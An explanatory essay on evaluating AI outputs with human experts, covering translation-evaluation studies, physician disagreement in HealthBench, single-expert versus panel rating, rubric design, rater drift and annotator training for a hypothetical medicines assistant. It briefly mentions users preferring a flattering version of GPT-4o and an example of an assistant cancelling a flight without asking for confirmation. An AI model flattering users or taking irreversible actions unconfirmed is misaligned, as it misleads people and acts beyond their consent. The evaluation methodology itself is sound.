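Among professionals, the error scheme hardly changed the rankings. However, the researchers chose the penalties for each type of error partly to match the simple-scale rankings, which weakens the evidence that the two methods agree. The scheme had a clearer effect on agreement between pairs of translators, which rose from 0.304 to 0.584 for English to German and from 0.169 to 0.412 for Chinese to English. The scheme also cost three times as much as the simple scale.

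To compare agreement, the researchers had to sort the error scores into seven bands. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, point out that the results of such comparisons depend on where researchers draw the bands. The improvement appeared in both language pairs, but its size is therefore uncertain.

Expertise probably mattered more than the detailed scheme for ranking the systems. Freitag and colleagues thought the simple scale was sufficient for a competition like WMT, provided professionals used it. But anyone testing the medicines assistant also needs to know which replies are dangerous, and a method that ranks systems well can still score single items unreliably. The professionals' two sets of scores correlated only moderately on individual segments, at about 0.5.

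The study didn't have crowdworkers use the error scheme, and an evaluator would need that comparison before giving a rubric to lay readers. It also doesn't show that one expert is enough. Even with the scheme, the strictest of the six Chinese-to-English translators gave an average penalty of 6.27 points per segment, while the most lenient gave 3.50.

An earlier version of the paper suggests that one expert rating per item can be enough to rank systems. Freitag and colleagues simulated evaluations with a single professional rating for each segment. They estimated that coming close to the full ranking would take 951 segments per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. But these ratings came from six translators, so no one person's habits decided the result.

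### What later translation evaluations adopted

Translation researchers had used crowdworkers as evaluators partly because earlier studies supported the practice. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that those studies had tested older systems and might not apply to better ones. Noticing that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning takes more skill than noticing a garbled one.

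Later evaluations kept skilled annotators but often simplified the scheme. Kocmi and colleagues introduced Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as major or minor without assigning categories, then score the segment from 0 to 100. They tested it on 13 English-to-German translations, using native German speakers who were translators or bilingual as annotators. They compared the results with those of professionals experienced in MQM, who earned twice as much per hour.

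Both methods ranked 94.9% of the pairs in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM evaluation. ESA was also faster, typically taking 34 seconds per segment compared with 49. So people with less specialised training can rank systems well if the method makes them look for errors before they give a score. But they still needed to know both languages, so the study provides little evidence about lay readers who check medical advice.

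The less specialised annotators were worse at pinpointing errors. As a test of attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. The MQM professionals marked 76% of these planted errors, and the ESA annotators marked 56%. The ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, so they often noticed a problem without marking it. Their scores are good enough for comparing two versions of the medicines assistant, but a developer fixing a reply needs to know what is wrong with it.

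ESA, the simpler method, is now common. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the competition used professional annotators and ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated, and MQM for the other two. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, so Freitag and colleagues' finding that people translate better than machines is out of date.

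Annotators using the same method can differ widely in how many errors they find. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, 2025) had their own annotators apply ESA to English-to-Russian translations from an earlier WMT competition. The new annotators found 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in the competition's own ratings. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the method. But their annotators also had extra examples of errors in their guidelines and spent about two and a half minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds in the competition. Better instructions and more time may explain some of the difference.

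Experts can also miss errors that a second look would catch. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that ratings improved when professional translators reviewed and corrected earlier annotations. A company that can afford two pharmacists could have the second review and correct the first one's ratings, although the second pharmacist's judgement would then not be independent.

### How often physicians disagree when they use the same rubric

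Medicine provides better evidence about how much the choice of expert matters. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether chatbot responses met particular criteria. Each case paired a response with one of 34 criteria, and usually two physicians judged it independently. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

If every case has a correct answer, we can use this rate to estimate how accurate one physician could be. Suppose each physician is wrong with probability *e* and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians then split with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a split rate of 22.5% implies that *e* is about 13%. Each physician would be right about 87% of the time, slightly less than the 90% assumed for the expert above. If some cases are harder than others, the average accuracy would be lower than 87%.

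#### What the variance figures mean

The paper also estimates that differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between criteria account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is unexplained.

The paper interprets this remainder as disagreement about particular cases plus physicians' inconsistency from one occasion to the next. But the remainder also includes real differences in quality, because the statistical model has no term for the case itself. If every physician agrees that one reply names the kidney risk and another doesn't, that difference is still part of the remainder.

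The rate at which two physicians disagree gives a rough estimate of how much of the remaining 81.8% of the variance is due to disagreement. For yes/no ratings, the variance due to disagreement is half that rate, or about 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% due to differences in physicians' general strictness leaves about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points for disagreement. The other 22 or so reflect differences between responses on which physicians agree.

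The 2.4% figure means only that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient overall than the rest. It doesn't show that any physician will do, because two physicians can pass the same share of responses and still pass different ones. The two pharmacists in the kappa example each passed 80 replies but disagreed on 20. Dropping outliers therefore does little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

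#### Borderline cases and missing information

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses, and split on those in between. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because the study measured quality by how many physicians passed a response, and physicians can't split much on a response that nearly all of them pass. But the pattern remained, though weaker, when the researchers left each case out of its own quality measure.

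A second qualified physician with the same rubric would therefore often give a different verdict on a borderline item. If only one physician rates each item, the results won't show this disagreement, and the assistant's score will look just as precise even though some passes and fails depended on which physician the company hired.

Some of the disagreement is preventable. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% of cases where the medical answer itself was uncertain. This supports specifying the patient's situation in the rubric, as the ibuprofen rubric does by assuming an adult who takes only lisinopril. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split, so supplying it would leave most disagreements in place.

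A better rubric might help more. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians split, which suggests that choosing among HealthBench's existing criteria wouldn't reduce disagreement much. But all 34 criteria came from the same project, so the study can't show the effect of a much more specific rubric with rulings on borderline cases. Physicians split 25.8% of the time on criteria about emergency referrals, and a company could probably reduce that by writing a referral threshold into the rubric.

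Some of the splits may also come from physicians who would have judged the same case differently a second time. The study can't measure this because no physician judged a case twice. Experts in other fields often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In a study the paper cites, pathologists who read the same borderline breast biopsies twice gave the same answer only 53% of the time. When Kocmi and colleagues had professional translators repeat their MQM annotations after two months, the errors they marked overlapped with their earlier ones in only about 30% of cases. Using a single expert removes disagreement between people from the data, but not this inconsistency.

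### When one expert with a rubric is the better choice

No study seems to test the claim directly. A direct test would have one expert with a rubric and a panel without one judge the same AI outputs, then compare both sets of judgments with independently established verdicts. It would also need to test an expert without the rubric and a panel with it, to show whether expertise or the rubric made the difference. Freitag and colleagues come closest, but they used groups of professionals rather than a single expert, did not have crowdworkers use the error scheme, and treated the professionals' own error-based ratings as the standard.

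The indirect evidence supports the claim when a criterion has a correct answer that lay people can't recognise, such as whether a reply suggests a dangerous substitute for ibuprofen. Adding lay annotators won't help if most of them miss the danger. One expert is also a reasonable choice for comparing systems on many items, as long as the expert judges every item without knowing which system wrote which reply.

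The claim that one expert is more accurate than a panel is much weaker if the panel can use the rubric too. Once a pharmacist has put the kidney risk in the rubric, checking whether a reply names it takes only careful reading. Several trained lay annotators may do this more accurately than one pharmacist, because voting corrects occasional lapses. Practitioners have good reasons to recommend a single expert, such as speed and a consistent standard, but these don't show that the expert rates more accurately than a trained panel.

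One expert is also a poor choice when a borderline verdict has serious consequences. If the company will release the assistant only when no reply fails an essential safety criterion, a single pharmacist's mistake could determine whether it is released. If three pharmacists were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority verdict would be right 97% of the time. They would still need the rubric so that all three apply the same standard.

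The claim doesn't apply to criteria without a correct answer, such as whether patients feel respected. Kumar and colleagues' results on empathy suggest that five patients without a rubric would be more informative about tone than one expert with a rubric. Five patients are still far too few to represent everyone who uses the assistant.

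## Running an evaluation with a single domain expert

Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up AI evaluations, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator". In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), he argues that giving one person the final say on quality, even if they take advice, prevents conflicts between annotators and the paralysis of having too many people involved. His longer guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, adds that relying on one expert keeps judgments consistent and gives that expert a sense of ownership.

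For the medicines assistant, a single pharmacist could settle a dispute about a reply the same afternoon, while a panel would have to meet. The expert's sense of ownership is a more doubtful advantage. Husain notes that experts who have helped shape an AI product are more likely to approve of it. That helps a company launch the product, but it is a conflict of interest for someone deciding whether it is safe.

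Husain makes exceptions for larger organisations and for companies that work across several domains or cultures. He also suggests that a company that seems to need five experts for one interaction may have scoped its product too broadly. But even a short reply about ibuprofen can need a pharmacist to check the dose and several patients to judge the tone. Shankar and Husain (2026), in *Evals for AI Engineers*, acknowledge that in fields such as medical advice nobody has the expertise to catch every type of error.

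This advice comes from consulting experience, not a controlled study, and nobody knows whether Husain's clients would have done better with three experts. *AI Evals*, a collection of answers he wrote with the researcher Shreya Shankar, warns that it contains "sharp opinions" and not universal truths. In *How to Leverage Domain Expertise*, a talk that draws on software for writing clinical notes, Lovejoy (2026) also recommends one principal expert with clear accountability, but this too is a practitioner's opinion.

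*Build an expert judge*, on Google's Chrome for Developers site, accepts one expert as a fast way to start, but warns that an LLM judge built on one person's ratings will inherit that person's biases. It recommends two experts on a tight budget and calls three or more the "gold standard". It cites no study to support this advice.

A company can get much of the benefit of using several experts by having a second expert rate a random sample of the replies. If one pharmacist rates 100 replies, having a second rate 20 of them adds only a fifth to the cost, whereas having two more rate all 100 triples it. The smaller check will probably reveal any large difference between the two pharmacists' standards, but it won't correct mistakes on the other 80 replies.

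### From choosing the expert to writing the rules

The expert should know both the subject and the users. Husain's examples include a psychologist for a mental health assistant and a customer service director for a support chatbot. In a small company the founder may have to be the expert, in which case Husain recommends checking the founder's assumptions against user feedback. For the medicines assistant, a pharmacist who talks to patients every day is probably a better choice than a more senior one who mostly manages staff. The expert can also come from outside the company. *AI Evals* cites AnkiHub, which hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its system for medical content.

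Next, the company gathers varied items. Husain varies what the user wants the product to do, the situation it has to handle, and the kind of user. Patients might ask the medicines assistant about interactions, doses or side effects. They might give all the relevant facts, forget to mention a drug, or ask something the assistant shouldn't answer. They might be new to the medicine, used to it, or asking for a relative. That makes 27 combinations. Real questions are best, but a language model can write questions to fill the gaps, as long as the replies come from the assistant itself.

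Everything the expert needs should be on one screen. The pharmacist would see the conversation as the patient saw it, the patient's age and list of medicines, and the official product information. A pharmacist who has to open other programs to check a dose will eventually stop checking. The screen should also show which of these facts the assistant had, because an assistant that ignored the patient's lisinopril needs a different fix from one that never received the list of medicines.

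The expert marks each reply pass or fail, depending on whether it achieved what the user needed, and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The critique matters because evaluators can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), LLM judges and clinicians assessed whether medical chatbot answers left out critical information. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasoning fully matched only 24.6% of the time. A developer who saw only the verdicts wouldn't know which omission to fix.

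Husain starts with about 30 items and continues until he sees no new kinds of failure. *AI Evals* now recommends reviewing at least 100. The reviewer does the first 30 entirely by hand, then has an AI agent help find similar failures among the rest. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures.

These numbers are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If 5% of replies have a particular fault, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of missing it, and a sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance. If only 1% of replies have the fault, a sample of 100 still has a 37% chance of missing it. For the medicines assistant, the company should therefore also write questions designed to provoke dangerous replies.

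Finally, the expert groups critiques that describe the same problem and writes a rule for each group that matters. For example, if several critiques are about the assistant assuming that the patient took no other medicines, the rule might be, "The assistant must ask about the patient's other medicines if the answer depends on them and the patient hasn't listed them."

*AI Evals* advises against writing a detailed rubric before this review, because reviewers checking its criteria may overlook other problems. Chrome for Developers instead has the experts define strict criteria first. Because reviewers' criteria can change as they read outputs (criteria drift), the pharmacist should write down only the essential safety warnings beforehand.

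### Two verdicts that another expert could reverse

Two of Husain's examples show why critiques need to become rules. In one, a user asks to cancel a flight booked for next week, and the AI cancels it and sends a confirmation email. The reply passes because it did what the user asked, although the critique says the AI should have asked for confirmation first. In the other, a user wants help with a billing statement, and the AI asks for an account number and full name. This reply fails because the AI asked for sensitive information without first securely verifying the user's identity.

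Both critiques call the missing step a "critical oversight", but only one of the replies fails. The examples show how much a pass-or-fail judgment can depend on how one person weighs speed against safety. They are simplified illustrations, so they don't show that Husain's clients got inconsistent ratings.

An airline manager who has dealt with customers who lost non-refundable tickets might reasonably fail the first reply, because the user may have had two flights that week and the AI never checked which one to cancel. A call-centre manager might reasonably pass the second, because staff often need a name and account number to find the account before they can verify anyone, and the AI hadn't yet revealed anything.

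Two written rules would settle the matter:

- Before an action that the user can't reverse for free, the assistant must describe exactly what it will do and wait for the user to agree.
- The assistant may ask for a name and account number to find an account, but must verify the user's identity before revealing or changing anything.

If cancelling the flight costs money, these rules reverse both verdicts. Another company could reasonably choose different rules, for example by forbidding users from typing account numbers into the chat. Anthropic describes a good task as one where two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and neither example meets that standard until somebody chooses a rule.

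The critiques made the inconsistency visible. A developer who saw only the verdicts might have concluded that any reply passes if it completes the request.

### When the expert's taste becomes the standard

An expert can be consistent and still apply a standard that few colleagues share. Berger, van der Linde and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, asked German hospital pharmacists to rate the value of pharmacists' advice to change a patient's treatment, based on its effects on the patient, costs and the hospital's work. Of the 79 pharmacists, 61 rated the same 20 cases again after two weeks.

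Individual pharmacists were fairly consistent in their own ratings, with average intraclass correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. But agreement between pharmacists (Krippendorff's alpha) was below 0.67 for all three kinds of effect, which the researchers classed as poor. Agreement was even lower among the 31 pharmacists with at least ten years' experience in clinical services. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, and judging the value of advice is harder than checking for a missing warning. Still, hiring a more experienced pharmacist wouldn't necessarily have brought the company closer to a shared standard.

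The expert's personal taste often shows in their critiques. "The reply omits the kidney risk" refers to a criterion, while "I wouldn't have put it like that" probably doesn't. The best check is to have a second expert rate a random sample without seeing the first one's verdicts. The second expert should have had no part in building the assistant, so that a sense of ownership doesn't affect both sets of ratings. If the two disagree, Chrome for Developers advises fixing the rubric before anyone rates more items.

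Some disagreement is normal. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether AI models had answered clinical questions correctly. Their average agreement ranged from 80% to 89% across the models, with a kappa between 0.56 and 0.66. Some of these results fall below the minimum kappa of 0.61 that Chrome for Developers recommends. With only 20 replies, kappa is too imprecise to be a useful pass mark, and the company will learn more from discussing each disagreement.

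Two pharmacists can also share a standard that doesn't work for patients, so the company should compare their verdicts with what users do. It could show patients some replies that passed and ask what they would do next. If a fifth of them would take the ibuprofen before asking anyone, the replies aren't working, even if the pharmacists find them clear. Thumbs-up ratings are a weaker check, because users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

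### Drift and fatigue

Experts' standards can change without their noticing. Phillip Carter, the expert in one of Husain's projects, read an LLM judge's explanations and realised, "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases." This can happen even when experts wrote the standard themselves. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, using labels they had created. When they repeated the task weeks or months later, the kappa between their earlier and later labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. This is an extreme case, since the task had no correct answers and the seven labels had names but no definitions.

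Few researchers check whether annotators agree with themselves when they label the same item again. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 language-technology papers and found only 56 that reported this. They also had 16 crowdworkers repeat four labelling tasks after two weeks, and the workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The researchers had chosen items on which people disagreed, so ordinary items would probably give a higher figure.

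Chrome for Developers suggests that a single expert blindly re-rate a random 10% of items a week later. Suppose a pharmacist has rated 300 replies about medicines for a company. Ten per cent would be only 30 replies, so the company picks 60 at random and waits two weeks instead of one so that the pharmacist remembers less. It then shuffles the replies, hides the old verdicts and critiques, and has the pharmacist rate them again using the same rubric.

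| | Passes second time | Fails second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first time | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Failed first time | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 48 | 12 | 60 |

The pharmacist gave the same verdict on 50 of the 60 replies, or 83%. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so kappa is (0.833 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.56. It is more worrying that the pass rate rose from 70% to 80% on the same replies. If the company had used the earlier ratings for the old version of the assistant and the later ones for a new version, the new version could have appeared ten percentage points better without improving.

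Eight of the ten changes were from fail to pass. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the table alone doesn't establish that the pharmacist has become more lenient. The company should look at the eight replies. If six of them say "talk to your doctor if you have concerns", the pharmacist has probably started to accept a phrase that should fail under the rubric. The pharmacist should then reread the ruling and re-rate every reply that contains the phrase. If the eight have nothing in common, the cause may be carelessness or several vague criteria.

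Fatigue can look similar, but it appears within a session. If the replies are in random order, the pass rate should be about the same at the beginning and end of the day. A pharmacist who passes more replies late in the afternoon, while writing shorter critiques and spending less time on each reply, probably needs shorter sessions.

To compare two versions of the assistant, the company should mix their replies and have the pharmacist rate them in the same sessions without knowing which version wrote each. Fatigue and shifts in the pharmacist's standards then affect both versions' ratings about equally.

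### When developers stand in for the expert

Husain calls it "a recipe for disaster" when developers act as the domain expert or choose a convenient substitute, such as their boss. A team that takes expertise seriously can still end up doing this. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-person university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The lead researcher spent 12 weeks in the team in the summer of 2025.

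The developers first drafted evaluation criteria from online advice, but found them too generic. They then paid teaching experts to improve the criteria in three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each. The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but some found it hard to remember to assess the criteria rather than the chatbot. They also couldn't see how rewording a criterion would affect the LLM judge's scores, so most of their edits were minor. One expert asked to see the criteria beforehand, and another wanted to edit them and watch the scores change.

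The team next asked experts to rate the chatbot's replies. For each reply, the experts had to read the whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This soon became too tedious, so the developers took over the rating. They believed the workshops had given them a reasonable sense of how the experts would apply the criteria.

The developers should have tested that belief, for example by rating 30 replies that an expert had also rated, then taking over only the criteria on which their ratings matched the expert's. For the medicines assistant, those would probably include whether a reply answers the question, but not whether it leaves out a drug interaction.

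The developers also wanted criteria that distinguished their chatbot from another model, and one suggested that a criterion might not matter if most of its scores were perfect. That makes sense for comparing models, but not for safety criteria such as the dose limit.

Szymanski and colleagues studied only one team, which consulted several experts instead of appointing one, so the study doesn't test Husain's method. Giving a single verdict and critique, as his method requires, might have been less tedious than rating several criteria. But the expert would still have had to read every conversation, and if a company doesn't set aside paid time for this, its developers may end up doing the rating too.

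### Keeping the expert's knowledge, and saving their time

If the pharmacist leaves, the company may have hundreds of verdicts but nobody who can explain the difficult ones. A log of rulings prevents much of this. Each entry should contain the disputed reply, the decision, the reason, any source, the date and the rubric version. To test the log, the company can remove the verdicts from some old replies and give them to a second pharmacist who has never spoken to the first. The second pharmacist rates them using only the rubric and the log. Where the two disagree, the written reason may be inadequate.

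Experts may have reservations about recording what they know. One of the teaching experts, who had given the team example conversations, described handing over "all my tips and tricks" to something trying to take their job. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether the company will use their contributions for training, evaluation or a commercial product. They also suggest recognition beyond hourly pay, such as authorship or shared rights.

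An expert with too little time is a more immediate problem. The signs are that unrated replies pile up and updates go out unreviewed. If the pharmacist needs three minutes per reply, 100 replies take five hours, which is manageable once a month but probably not after every small update. Husain has the expert review only a representative sample, at regular intervals and whenever something important changes. *AI Evals* suggests having non-specialists look for obvious faults, and having an expert spend an hour thinking aloud while reviewing a handful of conversations so that others can learn what to check.

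Chrome for Developers suggests saving more time by having a language model draft the verdicts and reasons for the expert to correct. *AI Evals* warns against using an AI agent's suggestions too early, because they can bias the expert's judgment. For the medicines assistant, the risk of bias matters more than the time saved, because a pharmacist who has just read that a reply is complete may be less likely to notice what it leaves out. The company could use drafts for minor criteria but not for the essential safety ones.

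## Training annotators against the rubric

Annotators don't always apply a good rubric. Some skim it. Others read it carefully but still accept "talk to your doctor if you have concerns" as telling the patient to check first, although that phrase fails under the ibuprofen rubric. When the wording leaves them unsure, they tend to use the standard they had before.

In *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 examiners who score medical students in practical exams. Even conscientious examiners who had studied the written marking instructions didn't know quite what to expect, because the descriptions stayed abstract until they had used them to judge a student. One examiner made private score sheets the evening before each exam, in effect creating a second rubric that no other examiner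 had seen. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* similarly reports that, for some people who rate search dogs, a written list of what each score meant wasn't enough.

Experts need training too. According to *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing medical trainees, clinicians judge by criteria they formed in their own training and practice, and two clinicians who watch the same consultation may care about different parts of it. These habits are often good, and a pharmacist who always asks about stomach ulcers before selling ibuprofen has a sound reason. But if that pharmacist fails every reply that doesn't mention ulcers and a colleague doesn't, the medicines assistant's score depends on who rated it. The pharmacist should propose ulcers as a new criterion and meanwhile rate by the existing rubric.

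### A training procedure

Most research on this subject concerns *frame-of-reference training*, in which raters learn what each score looks like by rating examples, comparing their ratings with agreed ones and discussing the differences. *Beyond rating accuracy* traces it to job appraisal in 1981, when two researchers proposed it because teaching raters about common errors had produced inconsistent results. For the medicines assistant, it could work like this:

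1. The trainer goes through about eight gold items, most of them borderline. Annotators rate each reply before the trainer reveals the correct rating and the reason for it.
2. Each annotator rates about 20 more replies alone, one criterion at a time, and gives a short reason for every fail.
3. The trainer discusses every error with the annotator who made it.
4. The group discusses any reply on which several annotators disagreed with the gold rating.
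5. If unclear wording caused a dispute, the rubric's author revises it. If the gold rating was wrong, the author corrects that instead.
6. Annotators take a test on fresh replies that nobody has discussed.
7. During the real work, the evaluator mixes in hidden gold items.
8. After each change to the rubric, annotators take a short test on the criteria it affects.

In the first step, it matters whether annotators score an example before or after they learn the agreed score. When Edwards and colleagues told examiners the agreed score in advance, the examiners tended to watch the performance more passively and found it harder to learn from. Annotators who have been told that a reply fails can easily believe they would have failed it themselves.

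Individual feedback takes the most time, but the trainer needs it to find out why an annotator went wrong. The same wrong rating can have different causes, which need different responses.

| Cause of the error | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator overlooked something | Didn't notice that 400 mg every four hours can exceed 1,200 mg a day | Show the calculation and give more practice with doses |
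| The annotator read the rubric differently | Thought that any mention of a doctor meant "check first" | Point to the ruling, and reword it if others made the same mistake |
| The annotator disagrees with the rubric | Fails "follow the dose on the packet" because patients lose packets | Explain the rule, pass the objection to the author, and ask the annotator to follow the rule for now |

If time is short, practice with feedback is probably the part of training to keep. *Rater training* reports an experiment that separated the parts of frame-of-reference training. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback increased the benefit. Instruction made raters agree more but did not further improve their accuracy. A two-hour presentation about the rubric could therefore make annotators agree more without making them right more often.

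### How Mei and colleagues trained their annotators

Few research teams describe their annotator training in enough detail to judge it. Mei and colleagues describe how they trained three students, one undergraduate and two master's, to code papers for their survey of human evaluation. The students had to answer 37 questions about each paper, and their training took three weeks. After an introductory meeting, they independently coded 10 practice papers, discussed in individual meetings where their answers differed from those of the two lead authors, and then coded five more papers. The leads also clarified ambiguous definitions in these meetings.

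For the last five papers, the leads compared 155 answers from each contributor with their own agreed answers. On average, contributors matched the agreed answers on 81% of yes/no questions, 69% of questions with one choice from a list, and 53% of questions that allowed several choices. The paper says everyone reached 73% agreement, but its suggested summary of the method gives 73% for the yes/no questions alone.

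That was probably enough for the survey's main conclusions. One of the leads also checked 105 of the papers the other coders had coded, and a finding such as "about half of papers include guidelines" can still hold despite quite a few mistakes.

Mistakes distort estimates of rare practices more. Suppose 10% of papers report some practice, and coders answer the question wrongly 19% of the time in both directions. They would correctly credit 8.1% of all papers with the practice (0.1 × 0.81) and wrongly credit another 17.1% (0.9 × 0.19), for an estimate of about 25%. The coders can't have been that inaccurate on every question, because they found no power analysis in any of the 284 papers. Some questions must have been much easier than average and others harder. A test on five papers can't show which, since each person answers each question only five times. Mei and colleagues say that estimates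 for single questions would have been too unstable to interpret.

For the medicines assistant, 81% would be too low. If an annotator is right 81% of the time on each of the four essential criteria, and the errors are independent, they will rate all four correctly for only 43% of replies (0.81⁴). The training is still a good model, particularly the individual discussions and the second set of papers. A company would need a longer final test, with enough items on each essential criterion to show where an annotator is weak.

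### Setting the pass mark

How well a test separates good annotators from poor ones depends on its length as well as its pass mark. Suppose it has 20 gold items and annotators need 16 right. An annotator who is truly right 70% of the time should score about 14, but may be lucky. The chances of getting exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right add up as follows:

0.130 + 0.072 + 0.028 + 0.007 + 0.001 = 0.238

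Almost a quarter of such annotators would therefore pass. A test of 50 items with the same 80% pass mark does much better.

| Annotator's true accuracy | Chance of passing if 16 of 20 are required | Chance of passing if 40 of 50 are required |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 8% |
| 80% | 63% | 58% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

Retakes remove much of a test's protection against lucky passes. If annotators may try three times with new items each time, someone who stays at 70% has a 56% chance of passing the short test and a 22% chance of passing the long one. It is fairer to give annotators who fail more training and then a longer test.

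A total score also doesn't show which mistakes an annotator makes, so the company should set a separate requirement for dangerous replies. For example, it could include ten and allow one miss. An annotator who catches 95% of dangerous replies would meet this requirement 91% of the time, and one who catches 70% would meet it 15% of the time. Allowing no misses would exclude 40% of the annotators who catch 95%.

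### Hidden gold items and retesting

Annotators may concentrate less on their three-hundredth reply than they did during a test. Gold items hidden among the regular ones measure how they rate during routine work. Annotators should know that some items are tests but not which ones, so the gold items need to look like the rest, and each annotator should see each gold item only once.

A few hidden gold items a week give only a rough warning that a rater's accuracy has dropped. Suppose a pharmacist rates 200 replies a week, ten of which are gold items. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time will get seven or fewer right in about 7% of weeks. If accuracy falls to 70%, that rises to about 62% of weeks. One bad week is a reason to look at the errors and talk to the pharmacist, and several are a reason to have someone re-rate the recent work.

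When the rubric changes, the evaluator should check the gold ratings before retesting the annotators. For example, if a new rule requires the kidney warning to come before any dose, a gold item with the warning in its last sentence changes from a pass to a fail. An evaluator who forgets to update that rating will mark down annotators who learned the new rule. The retest should also include replies that the change doesn't affect, because people who have just learned a rule may apply it too widely.

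Some teams also repeat the training on a schedule. In *The application of integrating medical humanities education into emergency skill-training scenario simulation*, the doctors who scored trainees had to reach an intraclass correlation of at least 0.8 on standard cases before starting, and they reviewed the scoring criteria every quarter. But no good evidence supports any particular interval. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, and none of them examined refresher training.

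### Whether training works

The strongest evidence for training comes from job appraisal. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, though it improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. Edwards and colleagues cite the average effect as 0.5 standard deviations, which means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters if accuracy follows a bell curve. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues compared the effects of training, assessors' background and team size on the accuracy of ratings of presentations from a simulated job selection. Training had the largest effect, although larger teams were usually more accurate too.

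Results in medical education are much less encouraging. Vergis, Leung and Roberston found 14 studies of training for physicians who assess trainees, of which four showed a benefit and ten showed none (*Rater Training in Medical Education*, 2020). Many were small, and only two included a power calculation, so some probably missed real effects. Thampy and colleagues found similarly mixed results, and no consistent evidence that longer training worked better.

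Two trials help explain why the results vary. *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023) tested almost directly whether a rubric is enough. The trial randomly assigned 36 physical therapists, who had 5 to 20 years' experience but had never examined students in this way, to two groups. One group had two 90-minute online sessions of feedback and discussion. The other received an explanation of the rubric and studied it alone. Everyone scored videos of an actor playing a student, with a script that determined the correct scores. The table shows their agreement with those scores (weighted kappa), split by whether they started below or above 0.6.

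| Group | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started low, trained | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Started low, studied alone | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Started high, trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Started high, studied alone | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Among therapists who started with low accuracy, studying alone helped at first, but the benefit had almost disappeared a month later. Training helped more and its benefit seemed to last, though the trained group had already discussed two of the three videos in the final test. Therapists who were accurate at the start gained nothing, but there were only 11 of them. Across all 36 therapists, the difference in improvement between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

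*Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the much larger trial, with 171 trained examiners from 12 UK medical schools. Those in the video training group scored two videos of students, saw an expert panel's score and reasons for each, and discussed them, which took about 35 minutes. The training had no significant effect on how much examiners' scores varied overall, but it did help examiners whose initial scores were far from everyone else's. On a borderline performance, they ended up about 3.0 points from the group's average on a 27-point scale, compared with 4.7 for similar examiners without the training. Examiners given the video training also had about twice the odds of failing a performance that only just deserved to fail. The researchers had planned these extra analyses in advance, which makes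 them more credible, though they are still less certain than the main result.

Both trials suggest that training mostly helps people who start far from the standard. The company could therefore test its pharmacists before training them, give most of the trainer's time to those with low scores, and use mostly borderline examples. Training may also help more with some criteria than with others. Thampy and colleagues mention a study in which training improved the scoring of physical examinations but not of communication. Similarly, training may improve ratings of whether a reply names the kidney risk more than ratings of how clearly it explains the risk.

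Training can also make people stricter without making them more accurate. In one study that Thampy and colleagues describe, doctors who attended a 90-minute workshop scored students more harshly than untrained doctors did, but their scores were no closer to an expert panel's. If pharmacists train between rating two versions of the assistant, they should re-rate some of the old version's replies after the training.

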